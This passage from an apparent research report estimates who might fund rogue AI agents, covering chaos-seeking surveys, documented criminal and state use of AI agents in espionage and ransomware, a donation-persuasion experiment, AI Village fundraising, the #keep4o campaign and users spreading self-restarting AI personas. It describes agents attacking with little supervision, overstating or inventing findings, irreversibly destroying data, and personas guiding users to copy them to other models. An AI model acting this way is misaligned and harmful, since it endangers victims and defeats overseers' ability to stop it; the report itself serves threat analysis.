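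| We need to tear down our institutions and start over | 2.26 | 4.34 | 3.92 | 5.69 |
| I need chaos around me or I get bored | 1.43 | 2.49 | 3.69 | 5.99 |
| I sometimes feel like destroying beautiful things | 1.07 | 1.29 | 4.14 | 6.57 |

The sizes of the groups varied by country:

| Country | Low Chaos | Rebuilders | Medium Chaos | High Chaos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 69% | 10% | 17% | 5% |
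| United Kingdom | 70% | 13% | 15% | 3% |
| Canada | 66% | 8% | 16% | 10% |
| Australia | 60% | 11% | 21% | 8% |

Rebuilders reject pointless destruction but lean slightly towards replacing institutions. Science News' *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn* reports that about 15 per cent of Americans desire chaos, which matches the combined share of the Rebuilders and the High Chaos group. Two-thirds of that 15 per cent are therefore Rebuilders, whose average answer about tearing down institutions is barely above the midpoint.

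Earlier press reports gave higher figures. Vice's *A Shocking Number of Americans Want to Just Let Them All Burn* reported that 24 per cent agreed that society should burn to the ground and 40 per cent agreed with each of the two statements about institutions. The Columbia Journalism Review describes the 40 per cent for "let them all burn" as people who did not disagree, which would include those who chose the middle of the scale. The four-country study fits the Review's description better, since only 15 per cent of its American respondents belonged to groups that agreed with the statement on average.

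The High Chaos group may include potential sponsors. On a scale from 0 to 10, its American members rated themselves 2.8 points more likely than the Low Chaos group to take part in an illegal protest. In Britain the difference was 0.9 points. Petersen and colleagues also found that people with a greater Need for Chaos were more inclined to share hostile rumours, both to amuse their friends and to mobilise people against groups they disliked. Someone with these motives might enjoy running an agent like ChaosGPT.

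But none of the seven statements concerns AI, and people who want disorder have easier ways to pursue it. They can share a rumour for free or support a politician who promises to break things. Young and Arceneaux, in *A need for chaos powers some Americans’ support for Elon Musk*, connect the mindset with approval of Musk's cuts to the American government in 2025. A person who hates powerful institutions may also hate AI companies, and so not want to pay for their models.

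In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a much smaller and more dangerous group, the "apocalyptic residual", who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them. He suggests that their motives might include ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity about what would happen. He does not estimate their number, but argues that among enough people, some will choose almost any action, however immoral or self-defeating.

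The danger depends on how many of these people have the means to act. Suppose that a fraction *p* of people belong to the residual, and that a technology gives *N* people the power to cause a catastrophe. If membership is independent of access, the probability that at least one of the *N* belongs to the residual is:

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If each person with the power to cause mass destruction has a one-in-a-million chance of using it, and 1,000 people have that power, the probability that at least one uses it is about 0.1 per cent. If a million people have it, the probability is 63 per cent. Bostrom's example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Ćirković, an astronomer who replied to him, proposes deradicalisation to reduce the number of people who would use such power.

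This argument applies only partly to rogue agents. Anyone with a payment card can run an agent, so *N* is already large, and a few people who want the worst outcome have probably tried. ChaosGPT got no further than web searches and tweets. So far, the limited abilities of cheap agents have done more to prevent harm than any shortage of people willing to give them terrible goals. That could change quickly if a widely affordable agent became able to do catastrophic damage.

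The apocalyptic residual is a different group from the 3 to 10 per cent in the High Chaos group. If one person in a million belonged to the residual, a survey of 12,250 people would have only about a 1 per cent chance of including even one, so it could not measure the group's size even if every answer were honest.

### From agreement to payment

Some respondents answer carelessly or as a joke, and this distorts rare beliefs more than common ones. Suppose that 6 per cent of respondents tick boxes without reading, and half of these happen to agree with an extreme statement, which adds 3 percentage points to the total. If 2 per cent of the careful respondents sincerely agree, the survey will show about 5 per cent agreement, and about three-fifths of those who agreed will not have meant it. If half of the careful respondents agreed instead, the same careless answers would leave the total unchanged.

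Arceneaux and colleagues found that members of the Medium Chaos group in the United States and Britain were prone to admit that they did not take surveys seriously, and the researchers mostly set the group aside. The High Chaos group could include people who agreed with everything, because agreeing with any of the seven statements raises the score. Petersen and colleagues tested for this by adding two statements with the opposite meaning, and the distribution of scores hardly changed. Automatic agreement therefore probably does not explain most high scores, but the test would not detect people who read each statement and chose the most outrageous answer as a joke.

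Even a sincere answer also doesn't show that a respondent would pay for a rogue agent. Someone who is furious with politicians can agree that society should burn without doing anything about it, while running an agent costs money every month, takes some technical effort and may bring legal trouble. A better survey would ask respondents to give up part of their survey fee for an agent's running costs, though most would still know that they were only taking part in a study.

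To go from holding a belief to paying for an agent, a person must think the belief applies to agents that exist now, see payment as the right way to act on it, come across a particular agent, send money and keep sending it.

In an imaginary poll, 5 per cent of adults agree that AI agents should be free to run without human control. The calculation below assumes 260 million adults, roughly the number in the United States. Every share is an assumption chosen for illustration and applies only to the people left after the previous step.

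| Step | Assumed share | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Agree in the poll | 5% | 13,000,000 |
| Mean it | 40% | 5,200,000 |
| Think it applies to today's agents | 20% | 1,040,000 |
| See paying for an agent as the right way to act | 2% | 20,800 |
| Come across an agent that needs money and know how to pay | 5% | 1,040 |
| Send any money | 2% | about 21 |
| Still pay after three months | 25% | about 5 |

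Applying all six shares to the 13 million people who agreed leaves about five active sponsors. The 40 per cent comes from the example of careless answers above, and the 20 per cent is close to the share of Americans who think sentient AI already exists. No comparable evidence supports the other four.

The estimate is very sensitive to these guesses. Doubling each of the six shares after the poll would give about 330 sponsors, while halving each would most likely give none. The poll result matters much less than the later steps together, since doubling agreement to 10 per cent would only raise the number of sponsors from five to ten. A famous agent could have far more sponsors, because many more people would come across it and learn how to send money.

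The number of sponsors also doesn't determine how much money they provide. If a very active agent costs $75 a day to run, five people who each gave $20 a month would keep it running for about 32 hours a month, while one person who gave $2,250 would keep it running for the whole month. A survey of 1,000 adults would almost certainly miss that person, and if it did include them, it would count them as one respondent.

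## Investigators' reports: criminals and states

Criminals and states already run AI agents, so investigators can examine what those agents did rather than rely on surveys of attitudes. AI developers, security firms and police forces published reports in 2025 and 2026 on agents that carried out large parts of thefts, extortion attempts and spying. People generally chose the targets and decided what to do with the results, so these agents were tools rather than rogue agents. But some stages ran with nobody watching, and the victims often paid for the computing.

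### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used its programming agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002, and confirms that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. The Stack quotes Anthropic as having "high confidence" in the attribution. The company spent ten days mapping the operation and banned the accounts as it found them.

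Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, meaning the individual steps of finding weaknesses, breaking in and sorting stolen data. It bases this on the pace and volume of requests, which at times reached several per second, too fast for a person to have typed them. People kept four decisions for themselves:

- which organisations to target
- whether to go from examining a target to attacking it
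- whether to use stolen passwords to get further into a network
- which data to take and keep

These decisions took only minutes. In one example, the agents worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing their findings and approving the attack. In another, the agents spent two to six hours on a database, and the human review took five to twenty minutes.

The operators had good reason to check Claude's work, because it often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, including passwords that didn't work. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The group also seems to have passed its access to other teams once the intrusions had served their purpose. The agents were therefore working for an organisation that wanted specific results.

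Several security researchers criticised the report. According to CyberScoop, the British researcher Kevin Beaumont said it lacked transparency, described things that existing tools could do and left outsiders little to check. A consultant quoted by The Stack said it gave defenders no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would help them look for the same intruders. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports similar doubts among independent experts. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), listed in the AI Incident Database, is about the estimate of the AI's share of the work.

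That estimate is uncertain because outsiders can't inspect the logs. Anthropic also sells the model and argues in the same report that its abilities make it valuable for defence, so the company had some reason to present it as capable. But if Anthropic exaggerated, people did more of the work than it claims, and the campaign was even less like a rogue agent. The attribution is a bigger problem for learning what states do, because the report offers no evidence for it that outsiders can test.

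### Spying with less supervision

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes two espionage operations that needed less human attention.

Anthropic links one of them to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware and, when they did, rebuilt it until it went undetected. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and collected victims' files without anyone present. People stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

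Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, ran the other operation against roughly 50 organisations. Thirteen of their agents ran on a schedule, collecting material from public websites, including American military and government sites. Some of the group's research continued while its members were away.

People still directed all of this, so the agents were not rogue. The Changsha operators read the agents' output and spent much of their own time developing the system.

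It is less clear whether a government paid for the Changsha operation. The material the group collected matched Chinese intelligence priorities. However, two of the operators were undergraduates, one of them applying for a job in offensive hacking, and the group concentrated its hands-on intrusions on victims inside China. The operators may have been working for the state, hoping to work for it, or selling to any buyer.

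### Criminals' agents

Criminals have also handed more of the work to agents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) reported a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, though people still directed it closely. It also reported a North Korean scheme to obtain jobs by fraud and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-written ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays.

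Anthropic's 2026 report describes attackers working faster and with fewer people. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it, breached a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected login credentials from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. A Russian-speaking criminal sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data stolen from one victim, then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. A French speaker hacking alone for political reasons got into at least 14 of 42 organisations connected with European politics.

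Anthropic concludes that people still made the decisions that mattered most to them: whom to attack, how to make money from the results, and whether the results were any good.

### JadePuffer

In late June 2026, an agent took over an organisation's database server, encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. When one login failed, the agent found and fixed the cause in 31 seconds. Michael Clark of the security firm Sysdig, who named the operator JadePuffer, calls the attack the first documented case of extortion driven from end to end by a language model (*JADEPUFFER*, 2026).

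The agent also ruined the extortion. It created a key that could have unlocked the data but never saved or sent it, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. The Bitcoin address in the note is a standard example from programmers' documentation, but it is also a live wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin. Clark can't tell whether the operator controlled the wallet or the model reproduced the address from its training data, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger.

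The agent acted less independently than the early headlines suggested. ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* reports Clark's clarification that a person set up the infrastructure, found the initial credentials and chose the victim. In Hindustan Times' *World’s first agentic AI ransomware attack, and an unchartered territory*, Juraj Janosik of the security company ESET likewise sees no evidence that the agent chose the target or started the operation. Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) adds that the operator looked distinctly unskilled.

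A person therefore pointed the agent at a victim but may have had little control over what happened next. Clark could not see the agent's instructions, so he does not know whether the operator wanted the data destroyed or failed to notice the mistake.

### The spread of agents in late 2026

In February 2026, Google wrote that attackers were only beginning to show interest in building agents. By November its investigators had found agents that turned newly released security fixes into working attacks and launched them with no person involved in those stages, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that a note on the attackers' server described the system as a pilot, and that the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Coin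 Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* notes that Google distinguishes this from an attack that is autonomous at every stage.

Governments were reporting similar activity. The FBI warned in November that various attackers had been using one open-source agent platform since at least August. According to an FBI statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), the platform lets people with little technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, a weekly note by the technology chief of Britain's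 National Cyber Security Centre, describes the agents' activity as low in sophistication but high in volume and pace.

### Who pays for criminals' agents

Criminals pay for some of their agents and steal the computing for others. A model provider identifies a customer by an access key, so anyone who copies the key can run an agent at the customer's expense. Anthropic found that the French-speaking hacktivist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. For about three weeks, ShinyHunters affiliates used a key stolen from one victim to attack others.

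Help Net Security reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled cases in 2026 in which fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day. In the worst cases, they reached $1 million before the abuse stopped. SecurityBrief describes an intruder who used a victim's cloud account to run AI and applied for a larger allowance of graphics hardware.

The owners of these accounts are victims, not sponsors. The thief still has to pay for anything he hasn't stolen, such as a server, but Clark puts the cost of an attack that uses stolen access at close to zero. Other criminals buy stolen access from resellers at a discount, though the sellers may cheat them. Anthropic found a group that claimed to sell cheap access to Claude but secretly supplied a different model and stole its customers' login details.

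Stolen access suits a short burst of work better than a long run. One network of hijacked computers made millions of calls to language models in about 24 hours before someone revoked the credentials. An agent meant to run for a year would need a steady supply of new credentials, or someone willing to pay for access.

### Why cybercrime losses are not a budget

The FBI's figures for reported cybercrime losses give a rough idea of how much money criminals take. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) gives a total of $20.877 billion for 2025, up 26 per cent in a year. The table gives further figures from an FBI brochure and from Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). The categories overlap, so their figures can't be added together.

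| Type of crime | Reported losses, 2025 |
|---|---|
| All cybercrime | $20.9 billion |
| All online fraud | $17.7 billion |
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion |
| Business email compromise | $3 billion |
| Crimes involving AI | $0.89 billion |

The AI figure comes from 22,364 complaints averaging about $40,000 each, and is roughly 4 per cent of the total. It does not measure what agents earned. According to Tom's Hardware, the FBI describes fake videos, fake social media profiles, and cloned voices and identity documents, all of which a person can make with AI and then use without an agent.

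The total may well be too low. CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026) notes that an unknown number of victims never report the crime, and the FBI's figures leave out most victims in other countries. Even an accurate total would not show how much criminals could spend on agents, because the money goes to many separate groups, which have to pay launderers, recruiters and staff before they can invest any of it.

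Criminals also have no reason to spend all their remaining money on agents. Suppose a gang steals $1 million and has $200,000 left after expenses. If an agent costs $75 a day and brings in $50, the gang will not want to spend any of the $200,000 on it. If the agent brings in $500 a day, the gang may run more of them until an extra one no longer pays for itself. The gang's budget for them depends much more on what the agents earn than on how much money the gang has. A rogue agent that sends the gang nothing would get no money on this basis, however much the gang had stolen.

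### The case for obedience

An agent that doesn't do what its owner wants can cost a criminal his income. JadePuffer's operator presumably hoped to be paid, but the agent destroyed the only thing he had to sell. Victims pay ransoms only if they believe they will get their data back, so if word spreads that a gang's agents lose the keys, its next victims have little reason to pay.

A disobedient agent can also expose its owner. Help Net Security reports that current attack agents favor speed over stealth and leave traces that make them easier to catch. An agent that kept operating when its owner wanted to lie low would leave more of these traces, and the owner could not stop it.

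For a state, the greatest danger may be escalation. A spy agency usually wants to gather information without causing a crisis. If it sent an AI agent to read a ministry's email and the agent shut down a hospital instead, the other government might respond as if the attack were deliberate, because it would have little reason to believe that the agent had acted on its own.

The cost of supervision is usually small by comparison. Supervision is worth paying for when

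$$p \times L > c$$

where *p* is the probability that an unsupervised agent makes a costly mistake, *L* is the loss and *c* is the cost of preventing it. In one of Anthropic's examples, human review took ten minutes at most. At $60 an hour, that would cost $10. If one unsupervised attack in a hundred led to a loss of $10,000, the expected loss would be $100, ten times the cost of the review.

This is a good reason for an owner to check important decisions, but not to watch constantly. Checks also become harder to sustain with more agents. If 100 agents each needed ten minutes of review every four hours, four people working without a break could not quite keep up. Anthropic expects autonomy to encourage more attacks with less human attention to each. A gang might reasonably skip reviews of low-stakes attacks, and could then miss what the agent does next.

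The argument also depends on owners being able to tell whether their agents are obeying them. Anthropic reports that criminals often give an agent a general goal without understanding the systems it works in. The platform in the FBI's warning makes this easier for people with very little expertise. Such a person may want an obedient agent and still fail to get one, much as MJ Rathbun's operator did. Criminals therefore seem more likely to produce rogue agents through incompetence or neglect than by deliberately releasing them.

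### Deniability

A state might launch an agent and then give up control of it to avoid diplomatic blame, as some builders do for legal protection. Investigators would have no later orders to intercept, so the state could more easily disown the agent's actions.

But a state has easier ways to hide its role. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites, with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, to a French advertising agency that seemed to change its politics to suit whoever was paying. Anthropic suspected that the customers had an interest in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, but it could not confirm who they were and found no evidence that a government directed the work. Hiring the agency gave customers deniability while the agency kept control of the AI. Stolen keys also hide who is responsible, because the activity appears to come from the keys'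 owner.

A state that wants deniability therefore has good reason to put a person or company between itself and the agent, but much less reason to leave the agent undirected. Wanting deniability could also lead to false reports of rogue agents, because a government caught running an agent might claim that the agent had escaped.

### Sabotage and runaway malware

Someone who only wants to cause damage has less need for an obedient agent, because he doesn't need a ransom or stolen documents from it. States have sometimes released malicious software that spread well beyond its targets.

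In June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, and the White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but victims had no working way to recover their data, and researchers concluded that its real purpose was destruction. JadePuffer's key could also have been lost deliberately, to destroy data, but the operator's apparent lack of skill makes a mistake more likely.

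Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, was built with more concern for control. It damaged centrifuges at its target, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, but also spread to computers in many other countries. Its designers had tried to limit the consequences by restricting the damage to a particular arrangement of industrial equipment and setting a date after which the program would stop spreading.

These cases are evidence that a state will risk losing control of its software, but weaker evidence that it will sponsor a rogue agent. NotPetya and Stuxnet ran on the computers they infected and made no paid calls to a language model, so neither needed more money after its release. A state whose agent used a commercial model would have to keep paying for something it no longer controlled. It could avoid this by giving the agent a downloadable model and letting it run on hijacked machines, but then the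 agent would no longer need a sponsor.

Many saboteurs also care about timing. A state that wants to disable a particular power station at the start of a war needs an agent that will wait for the order and leave other power stations alone.

### Abandoned operations

An agent could also become rogue because its owners leave, whether through arrest, a quarrel or a change of plans.

Conficker, a program that appeared in late 2008, is a partial precedent. It infected millions of computers and, like NotPetya, ran at its victims' expense. Its creators made little use of the network, perhaps because it had attracted so much attention, but infected machines kept trying to contact them for years.

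An abandoned agent would usually stop sooner, because its credit would run out or the owner of a stolen key would notice the bill. Anthropic banned the accounts in every case it reported, which would have stopped any agent that relied on them. An agent running a downloadable model on its owner's machine could last longer. A government programme might keep an agent going by accident, if one office renewed the budget every year after another had stopped reading the results. None of the operations in these reports is known to have kept running after its owners lost interest.

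### Criminals and states compared

According to CyberScoop's account of Anthropic's 2026 report, AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers once had over lone criminals. The two groups still differ in other ways that affect whether they could sponsor a rogue agent.

| | Criminals | States |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Depends on income from crime; stolen computing reduces costs | Public money, which does not have to earn a return |
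| Patience | Usually want money soon | Can wait years for information or a chance to use their access |
| Models and computing | Commercial and downloadable models, often on stolen accounts | The same, and some can build their own |
| Punishment | Arrest, prison and loss of the proceeds | Sanctions or retaliation; staff at home rarely face a foreign court |

Their thefts show the difference in patience. One suspected ShinyHunters breach went from first access to bulk theft within hours, and the thieves could demand money immediately. The Russian group spent several days studying the vision system of a military drone. Knowledge of that system might be useful for years but would not bring in money quickly.

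Few criminals can build a capable model. Google found that Xanthorox, an underground service advertised as an independent model, relied on commercial ones. States have more options, but GTG-1002 chose a model from Anthropic, an American company, and lost access when Anthropic banned its accounts. A state that wanted an agent no foreign company could switch off would have to use a downloadable model or build its own, and accept any loss in quality.

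The risk of punishment gives criminals a strong personal reason to stay in control of an agent, or at least be able to shut it down. State hackers are often safer from punishment. In 2020, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks, but could not bring them to trial while they stayed in Russia. Their government can still suffer retaliation, and it has more to lose than a gang does if an agent starts a conflict.

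States are therefore better able to pay for a rogue agent over a long period, but they have more to lose if it misbehaves. Criminals are more likely to lose control of an agent by accident and less likely to keep paying for it afterward.

### What investigators can miss

Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) notes that the most common use, at 67.3 per cent of accounts, was for offensive tools such as malware. An AI developer can see only its own users, so the study could not include anyone who ran a downloadable model on their own computer, where an agent would be safest from a developer's ban.

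The published cases are not typical either. Anthropic describes those in its 2026 report as the most notable and novel it had found. ESET found that the state-aligned hackers it tracks mostly used AI to speed up laborious tasks, according to BNT News' *Изкуственият интелект отваря нови възможности за кибератаки, предупреждават експерти* (2026). Google's chief analyst makes the claim in the title of ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, but it covers attackers who only ask a chatbot for help as well as those who run agents.

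Investigators often have to judge who is behind an operation from its language, targets and infrastructure, some of which an operator can fake. For example, Russian comments on a server suggest that a Russian speaker wrote them, but do not show who employs that person.

Rogue agents may also be harder to find than directed ones. Suppose there are 100 directed operations and ten rogue agents, and investigators find half of the directed operations but have only a 5 per cent chance of finding each rogue agent. They would report about 50 directed operations and have a 60 per cent chance of finding no rogue agents.

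Investigators might also find a rogue agent without recognising it. Clark could read the code that JadePuffer's agent ran, but not the agent's instructions or any messages from its operator. If the operator had abandoned the agent an hour into the attack, the code might have looked the same.

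## Experiments and campaigns: whether agents can win new sponsors

An agent that can write to strangers might win over sponsors who would otherwise never have thought of paying for one. If so, a count of people who already sympathise with rogue agents would underestimate the number of potential sponsors. AI can persuade people in an experiment to give small sums to charity. Agents have had much less success raising money from the public, who are not paid to listen, and there is very little evidence about appeals for an agent's own running costs.

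### The donation experiment

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared an AI model with professional fundraisers. They recruited 2,888 people through Prolific and randomly assigned each to a typed conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of the fundraisers or, as a control, with an AI that discussed a neutral topic. The persuasive conversations typically lasted about ten minutes. Afterwards, each participant decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children.

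The canvassers were strong competition. All 18 came from AppcoUK, a firm that raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The researchers paid them £140 an hour and offered prizes of up to £1,000. They instructed the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

| Conversation partner | Participants | Extra donation per person, compared with the control group | 95% confidence interval |
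|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,528 | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |
| Canvassers | 1,019 | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |

The AI raised more than three times as much extra money per person as the canvassers did. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, and donors gave about 13 pence more.

AI also beat champion debaters in the same researchers' experiments on political opinions. The researchers attribute this largely to the amount of information AI can deliver. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and was only as persuasive as debaters they had coached. The researchers did not test whether the volume of claims also explains the donations. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. Whether they felt that a partner had lied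 had almost no connection with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. An agent looking for sponsors could therefore make false claims about its situation with little risk that readers would notice.

The experiment made giving easy. The researchers supplied the pound, paid people for their time and found the participants, so the AI never had to get anyone's attention. The sums were also tiny. At $1.30 to the pound, an agent that costs $75 a day would need about 270 conversations a day to cover its costs, if each were as productive as the AI's conversations in the experiment. An AI can hold many conversations at once, but it would still have to find 270 willing people every day. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the results might differ for larger or recurring donations.

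### If the money went to the AI

The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, whereas a sponsor would know. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work that did not find that labelling a message as AI-generated made it less persuasive, but readers may be more suspicious when the AI is also asking for money.

Most people already accept that helping sick or hungry children is good, so the AI only had to convince them that a donation would work. An agent asking for itself could say just as concretely that $75 buys another day of operation, but it would also have to explain why anyone should want that. Only about a sixth of Americans in the Sentience Institute's survey thought that sentient AI already existed, so an appeal to the agent's suffering would rest on a premise that far fewer people accept.

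An agent has some advantages over a charity. It can be entertaining, as Truth Terminal was when it asked Andreessen for money, and it can keep a donor company. It can also talk to the same person for months, whereas a canvasser usually moves on. These advantages might outweigh the suspicion for some people, but the experiment cannot show how many.

A dishonest agent could avoid the problem by pretending to collect for a charity and keeping the money. That would bring it income but no new sponsors.

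Researchers could run a simple, direct test by offering the same £1 bonus and randomly varying whether it goes to a charity, to an AI that runs only when someone talks to it, or to an agent that acts on its own. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

### What agents have raised in the open

In spring 2025, the organisers of AI Village gave four agents a computer each and a shared chat room, and asked them to raise money for a charity of their choice. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that the agents ran for 30 days, about two hours a day, and raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. In their final appeal, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, the agents listed 17 supporters for the first charity and nine for the second. If nobody gave to both, the average supporter gave about $76. The total of $1,984 was 28 per cent of the agents' $7,000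 goal.

By Bollinger and colleagues' estimate, that sum would pay to run one very active agent for about 26 days. But none of it went to the agents, and the donors may have cared much more about malaria or vitamin A than about who was asking.

The agents did some of the fundraising themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most effective of them, set up the first donation page, ran a Twitter account, sent out a press release and answered questions from the public. Others achieved little. Reddit suspended one for being a bot, and another kept putting itself to sleep, and Tekofsky and her colleagues could not work out why.

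The agents also had a lot of human help. Visitors to the chat room sometimes kept them on task and sometimes distracted them with requests for games and holiday plans. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted a thank-you email to donors and made up an address for it, a person had to explain why it could not be delivered. The organisers replaced weaker models as better ones came out and urged the agents to stop writing so many documents.

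In 2026, the organisers repeated the task with stronger agents, which raised only $510. Tekofsky explains in *More capable AI, less money raised* that donations in 2025 came mainly from people watching the agents, and that fewer were interested the second time. The public could no longer join the chat, and an AI fundraiser was less of a novelty. Partway through the campaign, an agent posting as gemini-3-1-pro reported $320 from 12 people, about $27 each, in *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!*.

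AI Digest, which runs the Village, lists Claude Opus 4.6 among the agents in the repeat. The same model easily beat the canvassers in the donation experiment. The two tasks differed, since the Village agents had to plan a whole campaign and nobody had given them a tested method of persuasion. Still, the comparison suggests that an agent's main difficulty is finding people who will listen rather than persuading them.

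It also suggests that later agents may raise less than early ones did. If people give partly because an AI fundraiser is new to them, they will be less curious about each further agent that asks. Two fundraisers are too few to establish this, and the closed chat room could explain much of the drop.

### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

GPT-4o attracted much more support without anyone asking it to raise money. OpenAI released the model in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, the company replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it from the menu. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. Willison quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promising to watch how much people used it before deciding how long to keep it.

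In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts on X from the August protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model, for instance as a friend or companion, and about 13 per cent described depending on it for work or similar tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and Lai notes that people may exaggerate grief or outrage when writing for an audience.

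On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that 0.1 per cent of daily users used the model, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Only paying users could choose it, so this figure understates its popularity among them. If one daily user in twenty had a paid account, 0.1 per cent of all daily users would be 2 per cent of paying ones.

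OpenAI retired GPT-4o despite a campaign to keep it. The main petition had over 13,000 signatures by 2 February and later passed 22,000, according to razomua.media's *Over 22,000 signatures to keep GPT‑4o*, which cites Business Insider. A smaller petition, *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers*, had 1,196. In the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), organisers accused OpenAI of "a calculated breach of trust", partly because they thought the company had broken a promise to give plenty of notice.

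*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) gives a fuller picture of what the campaigners wanted. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Just under half of the posts clear enough to classify made a demand. The table shows some of the categories, and a post could fall into several.

| Demand | Share of posts that made any demand |
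|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain and answer for its decisions | 46% |
| Restore GPT-4o or keep it available | 42% |
| Stop altering how the model behaves | 21% |
| Let users choose their model | 20% |
| Preserve the model long term, or let people run it independently | 3.5% |

An AI model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts, and Wu had not yet checked how well its classification of demands matched human judgement. The proportions are also of posts rather than people, and the average account wrote about ten posts. Even so, most campaigners were addressing OpenAI as customers who wanted a service to continue.

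A few asked for more. *Save GPT-4o* (2026), a petition to make the model open source, urged OpenAI to "give us the chance to carry it forward". If OpenAI agreed, anyone with a powerful enough machine could run GPT-4o, and OpenAI could no longer retire it. This would remove one obstacle to sponsoring an independent agent, although people who sign such a petition may only want to keep chatting with the model.

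Fortune (2026) reports that some users also tried to replace the model they had lost by setting up their own versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the paid interface through which programs call a model. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the retired models remained available there. But Wu found that on 17 February OpenAI withdrew the API version that matched the one in ChatGPT. The newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024, so users who paid for the API did not get quite the model they had lost.

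Nobody has counted these users. Only 2.3 per cent of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives, such as the API or another company's model. The share of people who moved may be higher, because someone who has found a replacement has less reason to keep posting under a protest hashtag.

### Users who spread AI personas

The campaigners wanted to keep a model for themselves. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025) describes people who went further and worked to spread particular AI personas. Lopez reports searching by hand through "hundreds if not thousands" of possible accounts, mostly on Reddit, and assembling a typical story from them.

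In a typical case, a user reported in April 2025 having "awakened" a persona in ChatGPT, usually with GPT-4o. By May, the user was posting the persona's statements about its own consciousness, and by June the user and the persona had a project together. Some users published "seeds", prompts meant to produce similar personas in other people's chats. Others saved "spores", files that describe a persona in enough detail to restart it later or on another model. Many set up forums or websites, and some campaigned for AI rights. Lopez adds that the AI often guided the user through moving the persona to another company's model.

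These users gave their time, accounts and sometimes reputations, all of which a rogue agent could use. A spore would be especially useful because a supporter could use it to restart the character after a company had closed the account. Lopez, the investigator, offered to archive people's personas and, with outside funding, to run them together in a community, which would have made Lopez a sponsor of sorts.

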